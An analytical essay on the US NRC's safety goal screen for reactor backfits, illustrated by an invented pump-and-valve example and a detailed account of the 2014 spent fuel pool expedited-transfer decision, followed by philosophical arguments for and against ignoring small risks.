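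Adequate protection is the American equivalent of HSE's tolerability limit, because a plant that falls short of it is not allowed to operate. Unlike HSE's limit, it is not set as a number. The NRC judges case by case whether a plant meets it, and normally presumes that a plant does if it complies with the regulations. The presumption can fail, for example when new information reveals an unforeseen hazard. The safety goals describe a lower level of risk than adequate protection, and most arguments over backfits concern improvements to plants already considered adequately safe.

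### The safety goal evaluation

The guidelines turn the "substantial increase" test for generic safety improvements at reactors into a calculation called the safety goal evaluation, which comes before the cost-benefit analysis. It is meant to identify requirements that the NRC should not impose generically because the remaining risk is already acceptably low. It eliminates them "independently of whether they could be justified by a regulatory analysis".

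The staff first describe the problem and the alternatives, and check whether one of the three exceptions applies. If none does, they estimate how much the proposal would reduce core damage frequency at a typical plant in the affected class. They use mean values, include earthquakes and other external hazards where they have the information, and have colleagues who specialize in risk assessment review the work. The size of the reduction determines what happens next:

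| Reduction in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | Next step |
|---|---|
| More than 1 in 10,000 | Go on to cost-benefit analysis, with high priority |
| Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 | A division director decides whether to go on |
| Less than 1 in 100,000 | Stop, unless an office director finds a strong engineering or qualitative reason to continue |

If a proposal passes the screen, the NRC presumes that it would increase protection substantially. The proposal then goes to cost-benefit analysis, and the NRC normally drops it if the costs exceed the benefits.

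Under the guidelines, the staff should consider an accident further, even when the reduction in core damage frequency is below 1 in 100,000, if it has more than a 10% chance of getting past the containment. It could do this by breaking the containment early or by going around it through a connected pipe. Improvements that affect only the containment don't reduce core damage frequency, so the cut-offs can't be used for them. The NRC judges these improvements case by case, as it must also do for hazards outside the reactor core, such as the spent fuel pools it considered in 2014.

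The lowest cut-off is a reduction of 1 in 100,000 in core damage frequency. With the same 2% chance of fatal cancer as before, this lowers the risk to the average person within 10 miles by 2 in 10 million a year, which is 10% of the cancer objective, or 0.01% of the background risk of dying of cancer. If one core damage accident in ten causes an early release, the reduction in the risk of prompt death is also 10% of its objective. Real improvements at the cut-off would usually reduce risk by less than this, because the 2% and 5% chances of death used in these calculations are upper limits. In effect, the screen is a de minimis threshold for improvements, set at no more than a tenth of the threshold for whole plants.

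### One proposal, and a cheaper one

Suppose the staff want 20 older reactors to install an extra backup cooling pump at a cost of $3 million each. The plants comply with their licenses and nobody claims that they fall short of adequate protection, so no exception applies. (All the plant figures here are invented.)

The staff estimate that the pump would cut core damage frequency from 4 in 100,000 to 2.8 in 100,000. The reduction of 1.2 in 100,000 is just above the lower cut-off, and the division director lets the proposal continue.

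For the cost-benefit analysis, the staff estimate that an average core damage accident at these plants would expose the public to 1 million person-rem and cause $10 billion of offsite damage. Each pump prevents an expected 12 person-rem and $120,000 of damage a year. At the NRC's value of $5,200 per person-rem, the benefit is $182,400 a year, or about $3.6 million over 20 years without discounting. That exceeds the $3 million cost, so the NRC can require the pump. The net benefit for all 20 reactors is about $13 million.

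Now suppose that a better valve would cut core damage frequency by 0.8 in 100,000 for only $500,000 per reactor. By the same method, each valve would produce benefits of about $2.4 million over 20 years, and the 20 valves together would have a net benefit of about $39 million. The valve is three times as good a bargain as the pump, but because its reduction is below 1 in 100,000, the analysis would normally stop before anyone calculated the net benefit.

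Adjusting for containment could keep the valve from being screened out. If 40% of the accidents it prevents would get past the containment, the valve prevents 3.2 early releases per million reactor-years. If only 5% of the accidents the pump prevents would do so, the pump prevents 0.6. The valve therefore prevents more than five times as many of the releases most likely to kill people quickly, and the staff should consider it further.

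The screen wouldn't apply at all if inspectors discovered that the existing valves didn't meet the conditions of the plants' licenses. Under the compliance exception, the NRC could then order a repair whatever the risk estimate or the cost. The screen also wouldn't apply if new evidence about earthquakes led the agency to conclude that better valves were necessary for adequate protection. Whether the NRC can require a change can therefore depend more on how the proposal is classified than on how much it would reduce risk.

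### How a goal for the whole plant became a test for each improvement

The health objectives don't obviously lead to this result, because they describe how much risk a plant may add in total, while a backfit analysis is about whether one change is worth making. The connection between the two developed over about 15 years.

Under the NRC's 1982 proposal, the staff would have kept looking for worthwhile improvements at plants that already met the numerical guidelines, comparing the cost of each further reduction in risk with its benefit, valued at $1,000 per person-rem. The 1983 version, which applied only for a two-year trial, said that the staff should do no further cost-benefit analysis once they judged that a plant met all the objectives. It also dropped the statement that society's risk should be as low as reasonably achievable.

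The 1986 statement left out the cost-benefit guideline and the instruction to stop that came with it. It allowed the NRC to use the goals to judge whether regulations were adequate, but left the details to later guidance. According to the advisory committee, the staff at this stage saw the goals as something the agency would aim for but might not reach.

In June 1990, the commissioners told the staff to use the goals to define "how safe is safe enough", guidance that the policy statement itself does not contain (NRC, 1998). They also asked for a formal procedure for checking every new regulatory initiative against the goals. They wanted the goals to apply to reactors in general, not to decide the licensing of a particular plant. In 1995, the staff incorporated the goals and the backfit rule into a revision of the guidelines, which contained the cut-offs. Travers (2001), then the NRC's senior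 staff official, wrote in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* that the policy statement was not a regulation but had shaped the guidelines that the agency used for backfits.

Under the 1983 version, the test was whether a plant met the objectives, but the screen depends on how large an improvement is. It can therefore reject an improvement at plants that miss the goal and let through a larger one at plants that already meet it. For example, if a class of reactors has a core damage frequency of 3 in 10,000, three times the benchmark, a proposal that reduces this by 0.8 in 100,000 will normally stop at the screen. If another class has a frequency of 2 in 100,000, one-fifth of the benchmark, a proposal that reduces it by 1.5 in 100,000 may continue.

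This screen makes some sense if the aim is to find the largest improvements. But then it can't be justified by saying that the remaining risk is already acceptably low, because it doesn't measure that risk.

### The case for the screen

The main argument for the screen is that it makes the NRC's decisions more consistent. Before the NRC had numerical goals, it could impose an expensive requirement to deal with a tiny risk while ignoring a larger one that had attracted less attention. The advisory committee admitted in 1987 that risk assessments could not produce precise values, but it thought the NRC and the industry would make more balanced decisions with the goals than without them. When the staff tested the 1983 goals against a few past generic decisions, the results were generally consistent with what the agency had done, although this depended on how the staff applied the goals and treated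 the uncertainties.

The screen also saves work. A full cost-benefit analysis requires estimates of doses, property damage, installation costs and much else for a whole class of plants, and the safety goal evaluation can end the process much earlier. FDA's exemption for the two dyes lacked this advantage. The saving is only partial because the staff still need a risk assessment good enough to estimate the change in core damage frequency, which is a demanding part of the analysis for many proposals.

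Another argument for the cut-off is that estimated benefits below it may not be real. An analyst who calculates a reduction of 0.3 in 100,000 might easily be wrong by more than that, while the cost to the plants is certain. Companies also need some assurance that the NRC won't keep changing the requirements they based their investments on. The guidelines allow exceptions for cases where the numerical test works badly. An office director can let a proposal continue, and with the commissioners' approval, the agency can adopt an improvement that does not strictly follow the goals.

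I find the consistency argument more persuasive than the one about uncertainty.

An estimate that is too unreliable to justify a requirement is also too unreliable to show that the requirement is unnecessary. The guidelines partly account for this with a threshold of 1 in 100,000, which was chosen to provide some assurance that weak data and differences between plants would not lead to screening out problems that deserve attention.

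### The case against it

The basic objection to the screen, as the valve example shows, is that it can reject improvements whose benefits far exceed their costs. The screen saves the NRC some analysis, but cost-benefit analysis alone would already reject any proposal whose costs exceed its benefits. The screen therefore changes the outcome only for proposals whose benefits are small but still exceed their costs.

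Those benefits look larger when added up across a fleet. An improvement just below the cut-off, applied to 50 reactors for 20 years (1,000 reactor-years), would have nearly a 1% chance of preventing a core damage accident. Whether it is worth making depends on its cost, which the screen does not consider.

Small improvements can also add up. Ten independent measures that each cut core damage frequency by 0.9 in 100,000 would together cut it by 9 in 100,000, almost the whole benchmark, yet each would fail the screen on its own. The guidelines tell staff to consider related issues together and avoid piecemeal evaluation. But the NRC's *Regulatory Analysis Guidelines* (2004) also contain criteria against bundling requirements in a single analysis, because a package could hide an individual requirement that was not worth its cost. That precaution is sensible in a cost-benefit analysis but less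 helpful at the screening stage, where a good measure can fail merely because its effect is small.

The screen applies only to new requirements. To relax an existing one, the NRC must show that the public would still have adequate protection and that the savings are large enough to justify the change, but it doesn't have to do a safety goal evaluation. If it dropped a requirement and core damage frequency rose by 0.5 in 100,000, restoring the requirement later would be a backfit with a benefit below the cut-off. Small changes that increase risk can therefore be easier to make than small changes that reduce it, although separate guidance limits the increases that individual plants may propose.

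Finally, the objectives cover only deaths. A severe accident can force people from their homes for years without killing many of them. In 1997 and 2000, NRC staff noted that the goals left out land contamination, a major consequence of accidents, but recommended against a numerical goal because the methods for predicting it were too weak. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, most of the advisory committee wanted the agency to explore broader changes. In 2013, the commissioners chose instead to update the guidance on cost-benefit analysis. Property damage can therefore count in a proposal's favor in the cost-benefit analysis, as it did for the pump, but it cannot help the proposal pass the screening that comes first.

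The NRC could keep the cost-benefit condition and drop the "substantial increase" test. A draft of its guidelines suggested that the test did not apply to backfits at certain facilities that handle nuclear material. NEI replied, in comments that the NRC published, that this was incorrect.

### New reactors and the Part 53 rule

Core damage frequency suits the water-cooled reactors now operating in the United States but fits some newer designs badly. In some molten salt reactors, for example, the fuel is already liquid, so it is unclear what would count as core damage.

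NEI's 2019 guide deals with this by returning to the health objectives. The developer identifies possible accidents, adds up their risks and checks the total against 5 in 10 million within 1 mile and 2 in 1 million within 10 miles. The NRC endorsed the method, with clarifications, in 2020. In the same year the commissioners described their established policy on the safety goals and on safety performance as providing "an acceptable minimum safety standard for new reactors". This gave the goals a much stronger role than in the 1980s, when they were an aspiration.

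Part 53, the NRC's new licensing rule for advanced reactors, allows applicants to use the health objectives or propose another way to measure the plant's overall risk. The NRC holds that no single requirement decides whether a plant is "safe enough". The agency proposed the rule in October 2024. NRC (2026) responds to 915 comments in 152 submissions from commenters including industry groups, a state environmental department and private citizens.

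People on both sides have reasonable objections to this compromise. Those who want less reliance on the objectives can cite the commissioners, who concluded in 1990 that risk estimates were too uncertain for quantitative objectives to serve as licensing requirements. The uncertainty may be greater for a new design with no operating history. Even as an option, the objectives could become the expected standard, because an applicant who proposes something else has to persuade the NRC that it is good enough.

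Those who want firmer requirements can reply that a choice of measures makes plants harder to compare, when consistency was the main reason for the goals. They can also object that the objectives are too narrow to serve even as an option, because a plant could meet them and still threaten to contaminate a large area. Both criticisms have merit, and a mandatory number would be easier to enforce, but it would give legal weight to calculations that the NRC has long treated as only one part of a safety case.

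If the NRC kept the existing cut-offs, the screen could also block almost all new generic requirements for preventing accidents at new reactors. The NRC reports that the estimated risks of new designs are at least ten times lower than those of operating plants. If a design had a core damage frequency of 0.5 in 100,000, even a measure that prevented *every* core damage accident would fall below the lowest cut-off. Part 53 has its own provisions on backfitting, and the NRC would need different cut-offs for designs to which core damage frequency does not apply. Blocking new requirements would be reasonable if the risk estimates were right. If experience showed that they were too optimistic, the NRC might have to rely on the adequate protection exception.

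### The screen in 2026

The cut-offs for existing plants have changed little. *Regulatory Analysis Guidelines of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Noto, 2017), a draft fifth revision prepared for public comment, kept a single criterion for deciding whether a reduction in core damage frequency is substantial, along with the benchmark of 1 in 10,000. An accompanying appendix, the NRC's *Severe Accident Risk Analysis*, explains how to estimate changes in large early release frequency. In *Draft Final NUREG/BR-0058, Revision 5*, Doane (2020) asked the commissioners to approve the revision, and the NRC's *Adding It All Up* later described the full set of guidance as still awaiting their approval.

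In July 2026, alongside its proposal to drop ALARA, the NRC proposed a broad reform of reactor licensing. Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026) lists changes to construction, license renewal, accident analysis, fuels, siting and emergency preparedness. The list omits the backfit test, which suggests that the test was not a main target of the reform, though the detailed text may still include a change to it.

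One proposed change would raise the value of the safety improvements that the screen rules out, even if the backfit rule stayed the same. The NRC wants to allow license renewals of 40 years instead of 20, and eventually 100 years of operation. Each improvement would then have more years in which to prevent an accident. Over 40 years, the benefit of the valve in the earlier example would double to about $4.9 million per reactor, while its cost stayed at $500,000. The screen would still reject the valve, because the cut-off is a frequency per year, regardless of how long the plant will run.

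## The spent fuel pool decision of 2014

Operators put used fuel from a reactor in a deep pool of water, which cools it and shields workers from its radiation. The designers of American plants expected the fuel to stay there only briefly before going to a reprocessing plant. But reprocessing failed in the 1970s, and the permanent repository that was supposed to open in 1998 still does not exist, so operators made room by installing racks that hold the fuel closer together. Allison Macfarlane, who led the NRC at the time, wrote in *Chairman Macfarlane's Comments on COMSECY-13-0030* that pools often held four times as much fuel as their designers had planned.

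Most plants also have dry casks, which are sealed, air-cooled containers, but they usually fill them only when the pool runs short of space. During the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, many people wrongly feared that the pool beside the fourth reactor had drained and caught fire. The scare led NRC staff to study whether every American plant should thin out its pools by moving all fuel older than five years into casks. The staff recommended against this in November 2013, in the paper COMSECY-13-0030, and the commissioners agreed in May 2014.

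### How a drained pool can burn

Spent fuel keeps producing heat because its radioactive material is still decaying. The heat is greatest just after the fuel leaves the reactor and falls over the following months. If an earthquake cracks the pool and all the water drains out, air can rise through the racks and carry away enough heat to protect fuel that has cooled for some time. Fresher fuel may keep getting hotter until its zirconium casing begins to react with the air. This reaction produces heat, which speeds it up, and the fire can spread to older fuel that would not have ignited by itself. Fuel in a partly drained pool can be harder to cool than fuel in an empty one, because the remaining water stops air from entering the racks from below.

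The main danger to people far away is cesium-137, which stays radioactive for decades. In the NRC's simulations, a crowded pool without emergency cooling released an average of 8.8 million curies of it. Macfarlane cites estimates that the Fukushima reactors released 0.2 to 0.8 million curies into the air. A pool also lacks the strong containment structure that surrounds a reactor.

Since the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC has required operators to spread out the hottest fuel so that each hot assembly (a bundle of fuel rods) has four cooler ones around it to absorb heat. Thinning a pool therefore does not make a fire less likely, and the older fuel can even delay one slightly. Thinning helps because it leaves much less cesium in the pool to escape.

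### The earthquake at Peach Bottom

The staff modelled a pool at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania that resembles some of the pools at Fukushima. *Expedited Transfer of Spent Fuel from Pools to Dry Casks*, part of the National Academies' 2016 review of the lessons of Fukushima, describes the method. The staff assumed an earthquake expected about once in 60,000 years and estimated a 10% chance that it would make the pool leak. They then simulated the leak at five points in the two-year refueling cycle, with the fuel densely packed or thinned out, and with the emergency pumps and hoses working or not.

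The fuel overheated within 72 hours only if the pool drained in about the first 60 days after the reactor shut down for refueling, which is about 8% of the cycle. Multiplying the three numbers gives a rough frequency for a fire:

1.7 in 100,000 × 10% × 8% ≈ 1.4 in 10 million a year

In their more detailed analysis, the staff estimated the likelihood of a release at 1.2 in 10 million a year, assuming that emergency cooling fails. Working pumps and hoses made a release about 19 times less likely.

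Here is what the staff expected if a release did happen and emergency cooling had failed:

| Consequence | Crowded pool | Thinned pool | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective dose within 1,000 miles (person-sieverts) | 350,000 | 27,000 | 13-fold |
| Land closed (square miles) | 9,400 | 170 | 55-fold |
| People displaced long-term | 4.1 million | 81,000 | 51-fold |
| Chance of fatal cancer for an average person within 10 miles | 4.4 in 10,000 | 2.0 in 10,000 | 2-fold |

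A person-sievert is 100 person-rem. The NRC usually assumes 5 fatal cancers per 10,000 person-rem. At that rate, the crowded pool's dose would cause about 17,500 deaths and the thinned pool's about 1,350. These totals depend on the linear no-threshold model because they come from low doses to a very large number of people.

Thinning helps this much only if emergency cooling fails. When the staff assumed that workers started the pumps and hoses but some cesium still escaped, the collective dose was the same for both pools, 47,000 person-sieverts.

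### Why the cancer objective hardly moved

For the crowded pool at Peach Bottom, the staff's estimate was far below the cancer objective of about 2 in 1 million a year within 10 miles:

1.2 in 10 million × 4.4 in 10,000 ≈ 5 in 100 billion a year

That is about 1/38,000 of the objective. The staff expected nobody to die soon after the accident, so the pool also met the objective for prompt deaths.

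For the national decision, the staff extended the analysis to other types of pool and more causes of release, including a stronger earthquake, dropped casks and power failures. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Staff Evaluation and Recommendation for Japan Lessons-Learned Tier 3 Issue* (2013) gives the resulting cancer risk as 1.52 in 100 million a year. This was less than 1% of the objective, which the staff had recalculated from recent death rates as 1.84 in 1 million. The risk figure matches the product of the 4.4 in 10,000 chance of fatal cancer and the highest release frequency in any of the staff's cases, so it was not an optimistic estimate. Even if thinning had eliminated the risk completely, it would have reduced the average neighbor's risk by less than a hundredth of the objective. The staff concluded that thinning would bring "no more than a minor safety improvement".

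An accident that displaces 4 million people can look so small partly because the objective counts only people within 10 miles of the plant. Suppose 50,000 people live in that area (an invented figure). At a risk of 4.4 in 10,000, about 22 of them would die of cancer. Nearly all of the 17,500 deaths implied by the collective dose would be among people farther away.

Evacuation matters just as much. The staff assumed that the authorities would move people out of contaminated areas and keep them out until the dose had fallen to an acceptable level. This is why the neighbors' risk is so low even after an enormous release, and why thinning the pool only halves it. A release from a crowded pool would force many more people from their homes for much longer. Evacuation prevents cancers by displacing people, but the objective covers cancers and not displacement or lost land.

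Finally, the low frequency makes every expected consequence small. At a frequency of 1.2 in 10 million a year, an accident that displaces 4.1 million people displaces an expected half a person a year. Multiplying by frequency is sound in a cost-benefit analysis because the analyst starts with the whole harm. The health objective does this multiplication only on the small part of the harm that is left after evacuation, among people who live near the plant.

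### Costs and benefits

Although the proposal had failed the screen, the staff went on to a cost-benefit analysis to give the commissioners more information. The NRC's *Correction Notice* (2013) gives the results for each type of pool, in 2012 dollars and with future benefits discounted at 7% a year:

| Type of pool | Number | Cost per pool | Benefit, base case | Benefit, high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
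| Elevated, as at Peach Bottom | 31 | $52 million | $7 million | $73 million |
| At ground level | 49 | $51 million | $6.4 million | $77 million |
| New AP1000 reactors | 4 | $17 million | $4.6 million | $34 million |
| Shared by two reactors | 10 | $46 million | $7.3 million | $120 million |

In the base case, the whole program would cost about $4.6 billion and produce benefits of about $0.6 billion. On those figures, the NRC could have rejected thinning without relying on the health objectives.

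But the base case left out all harm more than 50 miles from the plant. For a pool like Peach Bottom's, thinning would avoid an expected 1,740 person-rem within 50 miles and 11,120 with no distance limit, so the staff had excluded about 84% of the avoided dose, and 89% for shared pools. Under the NRC's guidelines, the 50-mile limit applies to reactor accidents, and staff should choose a suitable distance for other facilities case by case.

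The base case also valued each person-rem avoided at $2,000. The staff knew this figure was out of date and tested $4,000 as an alternative. With the higher value and no distance limit, the health benefit for a Peach Bottom type pool rises from $1.6 million to $20.7 million, or to $31 million at a 3% discount rate.

The National Academies calculated that removing the distance limit and using $4,000 together raised the average benefit of the whole program, including avoided property damage, from about 13% of the cost to about 80%. For the shared pools and the new AP1000 reactors, the benefits exceeded the costs. In the staff's high estimates, benefits exceeded costs for every type of pool, even with the original distance limit and dollar value.

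The advisory committee thought the staff had also exaggerated the benefits by assuming that emergency cooling would fail at a crowded pool but work 95% of the time at a thinned one. The amount of fuel in a pool has little effect on whether a pump works. The assumption about the crowded pool matters most, because if cooling worked 95% of the time there too, large releases would be about 20 times rarer and most of the benefit of thinning would disappear. However, the staff's study of how workers would respond found that they would probably fail in several of the most dangerous situations. For example, a moderate leak soon after shutdown would leave them too little time. The National Academies therefore considered it prudent to assume failure in those cases.

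These figures don't settle whether thinning was worth its cost, but it probably wasn't for most pools and may have been for some. Even where the benefits exceeded the costs, the staff based their recommendation on the screen. They wrote that the expense was not warranted because there was "only a limited safety benefit when using the QHOs" (the quantitative health objectives).

### Four votes and a partial dissent

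The advisory committee supported the staff in December 2013. It agreed that the pools met the health objectives by a wide margin and that more detailed study was unnecessary. Five members added that moving so much fuel in five years would also carry risks. Workers would lift many more heavy casks and receive extra radiation, and experienced staff might have less time to run the reactors.

The commissioners voted 4–1 to accept the recommendation (Dillon, 2014, *NRC Decides Against Expedited Transfer of SNF to Dry Casks*). Kristine Svinicki thought the record overwhelmingly supported it. William Ostendorff pointed out that the pools at 20 Japanese reactors had kept their structural integrity through strong earthquakes in 2007 and 2011. George Apostolakis found no compelling evidence for faster transfers, although he wanted the staff to look into some of Macfarlane's suggestions.

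William Magwood also voted with the majority, but he had doubts about the cost-benefit analysis. The NRC had designed the method for reactor accidents, and he noted that a pool fire could affect a much wider area. In his published comments, he wrote that the safety goal screening nevertheless supported the staff's conclusion "on its own", so the weaknesses in the cost-benefit analysis mattered less to him.

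Macfarlane agreed that the staff should stop studying the five-year plan, because she doubted that plants could move several thousand assemblies so quickly, but she voted against ending the wider inquiry. She wanted the staff to consider transfers over 10 years, different racks and better arrangements of the fuel, especially during the first few months after it leaves the reactor. She saw no need for drastic action, but she thought the consequences of a fire would be "intolerable" and that health objectives and probability-weighted doses could not fully measure them.

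The Commission instructed its staff to close the issue, tell operators about the possible benefits of one alternative fuel arrangement, and report on the National Academies' findings when they appeared (Bavol, 2014, *Staff Requirements*). It also told them to consider dropping pools from the earthquake reviews that plants were carrying out after Fukushima, because it now regarded the risk as resolved for all plants.

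### Objections to the inputs

Many of the criticisms concern the analysis's inputs. A letter from 33 environmental organizations, *Expedited Transfer of Spent Fuel From Reactor Storage Pools* (2014), complained that the Peach Bottom study considered only earthquakes and complete drainage, and ignored the possibility that an accident at the adjacent reactor could keep workers away from the pool. It also pointed out that the staff never modelled the open racks that plants had originally used, because their "low-density" pool had modern racks with some of the fuel removed.

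Macfarlane likewise criticized the staff for considering only earthquakes. The criticism is accurate for the Peach Bottom study but not for the national analysis, which included other causes that made up roughly a tenth of the base-case frequency.

Neither study included sabotage, because the staff said security rules already dealt with it. The National Academies found this inconsistent, since the staff had assumed that the emergency cooling required by other NRC rules would fail. Magwood replied to similar criticism that fuel in a leaking pool would behave in much the same way whatever caused the leak. That may be true, but an attacker could wait for the dangerous part of the refueling cycle, whereas an earthquake has only an 8% chance of striking then.

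In 2017, Edwin Lyman, Michael Schoeppner and Frank von Hippel brought some of these complaints to a wider audience in *Nuclear safety regulation in the post-Fukushima era*, published in *Science*. They criticized the NRC for leaving out terrorism and harm beyond 50 miles. The NRC's staff had already argued in their analysis that the agency's security rules covered sabotage, and that counting harm farther away did not change the small benefit measured by the health objectives. The second argument is weak because those objectives exclude everyone more than 10 miles away.

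Some reviewers thought the staff had mixed cautious and realistic assumptions in a confusing way. At a meeting recorded in the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Materials, Metallurgy and Reactor Fuels* (2013), the project manager said the staff had tried to skew the analysis toward further study. Sanjoy Banerjee, a committee member, called parts of it "neither fish nor fowl". Another member, John Stetkar, said the base case understated the risk from earthquakes because it left out the most violent ones. But the full committee later found that the staff had used the properties of ordinary steel for the pool's stainless steel liner, which is considerably tougher, so correcting this would make a leak less likely.

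These disputes could change the cost-benefit result, but most could not change the result of the screen, because the actual risk would have to be about 120 times the staff's estimate to reach the cancer objective.

Evacuation is the exception. The environmental groups cited an NRC training exercise in which a pool at the San Onofre plant in California drains two weeks after receiving fresh fuel. The fuel catches fire within 8 to 10 hours, and people a mile away could receive 5,200 rem, far more than a lethal dose. The staff expected a slower fire and a successful evacuation, but a severe earthquake could also block roads and occupy the emergency services. In their base case, the release frequency for a Peach Bottom type pool was about 5.5 in 1 million a year. At that frequency, the pool would exceed the objective for prompt deaths if the average person within a mile had more than a 9% chance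 of dying:

5.5 in 1 million × 9% ≈ 5 in 10 million a year

This calculation is rough, and not every release would be as fast or as large as the one in the exercise. But it shows that the reassuring result depends heavily on getting people away in time.

### Objections to the screen

If every input was right, the screen would still have had trouble with pool fires. Using the staff's own 4.4 in 10,000 chance of fatal cancer, one can work out how often a crowded pool would have to burn before it broke the cancer objective:

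2 in 1 million ÷ 4.4 in 10,000 ≈ 4.5 in 1,000 a year

That is one fire every 220 years at each pool. With the 94 pools in the staff's analysis, the United States could have a fire about every two and a half years, each displacing millions of people, and every pool would still meet the objective. Nobody at the NRC would have tolerated this, but an objective that allows it is not a useful test of whether pool fires matter.

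Brian Wagner, a risk analyst at the NRC, raised essentially this problem in a formal dissent that the environmental groups attached to their letter. He estimated that a pool would approach the safety goals only if releases happened more often than about once in 1,000 years. For reactors, the NRC's guideline for large early releases is 100 times stricter. Wagner accepted that using the health objectives was standard practice and no alternative was readily available, but he thought the staff should have told the commissioners how poorly the objectives suited pools.

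His colleague Donald Helton objected to the screen's assumption that the risk to one nearby person is a reasonable stand-in for the total harm to everyone. He wanted the staff to ask the commissioners whether it made sense to use an individual objective for rare accidents with widespread effects, especially when it ruled out measures that might be worth their cost. Helton agreed with closing the national study and did not argue for immediate transfers. He expected thinning to fail a cost-benefit test at most plants but thought it might pass at many others.

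The staff acknowledged part of the problem, noting in their analysis that a pool fire could contaminate more land and cause greater economic losses than the reactor accidents for which the objectives were written. The National Academies added that the NRC had done little work on pool fires when it wrote the objectives. They also criticized the cost-benefit analysis for leaving out psychological harm. Three years after Fukushima, anxiety about radiation, insomnia and alcohol misuse were still unusually common in the affected population, although the authorities had forced only about 88,000 people to leave their homes.

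The screen also kept the staff from fully evaluating cheaper measures. They had briefly tested an arrangement with eight cooler assemblies around each hot one, instead of four. In one simulation, fuel in the usual arrangement caught fire after 40 hours and released 42% of its cesium, while the new arrangement released nothing in the 72 hours modelled. The new arrangement did not require a large purchase of casks, but the staff did not calculate its costs and benefits because the Commission had directed them not to analyze cheaper measures that were unlikely to provide a substantial safety improvement. The regulator relied on information for operators and voluntary changes instead of imposing a requirement.

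Magwood noticed that this depended heavily on timing. The NRC had required the four-assembly arrangement after September 11 as a matter of adequate protection, so it did not have to pass the screen. He thought that if the commissioners had known the new study's findings then, they might well have required an eight-assembly arrangement at many plants. By 2014, that change counted as an improvement to pools that were already adequately safe, and the staff thought it unlikely to pass the screen.

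Ostendorff defended the screen by arguing that regulators should be predictable. At a briefing in January 2014, reported in RW Monitor's *RadWaste Vol. 7 No. 1*, he praised the staff for applying the health objectives in line with Commission policy. The agency would have invited criticism if it had abandoned an established test because of public alarm over a fire that never happened. But the NRC was not entirely consistent in how it treated rare events. Magwood pointed out that it required some plants to install equipment to stop a fuel cask from tipping over in an earthquake during a brief operation that takes place once every year or two. In the pool analysis, by contrast, the NRC had treated the short time during which the fuel could ignite as a reason not to worry.

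## Arguments for and against ignoring small risks

Ostendorff defended the pool decision by arguing that the NRC had followed its own policy, which leaves open whether the policy was good. Philosophers and decision theorists have long argued about whether people should dismiss a risk just because it is small, and many of them think they shouldn't.

Ignoring a risk is different from accepting it. A patient who takes a medicine with frequent side effects accepts a large risk because the benefit is larger. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, point out that someone who ignores a risk excludes it before weighing it. Ignoring a risk also differs from ranking it low. A low-ranked risk keeps a small weight, so it can still justify a cheap enough remedy, while a risk the regulator ignores can't justify any remedy.

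### Four reasons for a threshold

The most obvious reason for a threshold is that regulators have more hazards than time. Adler finds this the most promising defense, and he gets to it by imagining an official who has no such limits. To judge a policy, she can take any outcome O and calculate:

expected value = P(O) × (value if O happens) + (1 − P(O)) × (value if O does not happen)

An ideal regulator who could do the calculations for every hazard would give an outcome less weight as it became less likely. The weight would shrink smoothly, without a sudden drop to zero, so she wouldn't need a threshold for ignoring small risks. Adler argues that this remains true if she cares only about health, and probably also if she cares about people's rights. Real officials can't do such calculations for every hazard, so they need shortcuts, and a quick check to decide which hazards get a full analysis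 may be a good one.

Regulators' limited time is a reason to ignore some risks, but it doesn't justify a fixed threshold, because an agency that doubled its staff should lower it. HSE, however, didn't base its threshold of one in a million a year on how many inspectors it had. How easily a hazard can be reduced also matters. An hour spent on a small hazard that a new label would eliminate may do more good than a month spent on a large one that nobody knows how to reduce.

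A second reason is that estimates of very small risks are unreliable. This is true, but it usually points the other way. Suppose an analyst's model puts a risk at 1 in 10 million, and she thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is wrong and the real figure is 1 in 10,000. Her overall estimate should be:

90% × 1 in 10 million + 10% × 1 in 10,000 ≈ 1 in 100,000

That figure is a hundred times the model's estimate. Allowing for error can raise a tiny estimate enormously but can lower it only to zero, so the analyst has a reason to investigate further or to rank the hazard by the higher figure. Adler identifies one cut-off that the analyst can't avoid. Infinitely many curves could relate dose to harm, and she has to leave most of them out. She may still go wrong if the curves she drops have a substantial combined probability and mostly err in the same direction.

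Some writers would also ignore any harm that nobody could detect against the background. Martin Peterson rejected this view in *What Is a De Minimis Risk?* (2002), using an example from Sven Ove Hansson that Lundgren and Stefánsson repeat. Substances A, B and C are equally harmful, each raising the risk of death by half a percentage point, or 5 extra deaths per 1,000 people exposed. Almost nobody otherwise dies of the disease A causes, so doctors can identify all five victims. B's disease normally kills 10 in 1,000, so the extra deaths can be detected only statistically. C's disease normally kills 100 in 1,000, so five more can't be distinguished from random variation. Adler adds that detection matters to a court, which has to establish who caused a death, whereas a regulator is trying to prevent the death. Undetectability makes an estimate hard to check, but it isn't a reason to ignore the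 risk or rank it low.

A final argument for ignoring small risks is that people accept comparable ones every day when they drive or cross a road, though they get something in return. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, argues that a risk should be judged together with the benefits of the technology that produces it and the views of the people exposed. Adler imagines someone who, for thrills, plays Russian roulette with another person using a bomb that has a 1 in 10 million chance of exploding. This is plainly wrong, even though the victim may run a larger risk on the way to work. Comparing a hazard with natural risks is no better, as Peterson noted, because some natural risks, such as radon, are serious. Everyday comparisons do help with ranking risks. A government that spends heavily on a one-in-a-million risk while neglecting dangerous roads probably has its priorities wrong.

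### A thousand small hazards

Peterson thought any precise threshold was arbitrary, since nobody can explain why a lifetime risk of 1 in a million is negligible and one of 1.00001 in a million is not. He proposed a vague limit instead. People can't say exactly where it lies, just as they can't say exactly how tall a tall person must be, but he thought a lifetime risk of 1 in a trillion was clearly below it. Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that whether even this risk is negligible depends on the context. If the world had 10²⁰ people, a risk of 1 in a trillion to each would kill about 100 million of them.

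A bigger problem is that people meet many hazards at once. Suppose someone lives with 1,000 unrelated hazards, each just meeting the NRC's cancer objective of 2 in 1 million a year, or 0.1% of the background risk:

1,000 × 2 in 1 million = 2 in 1,000 a year

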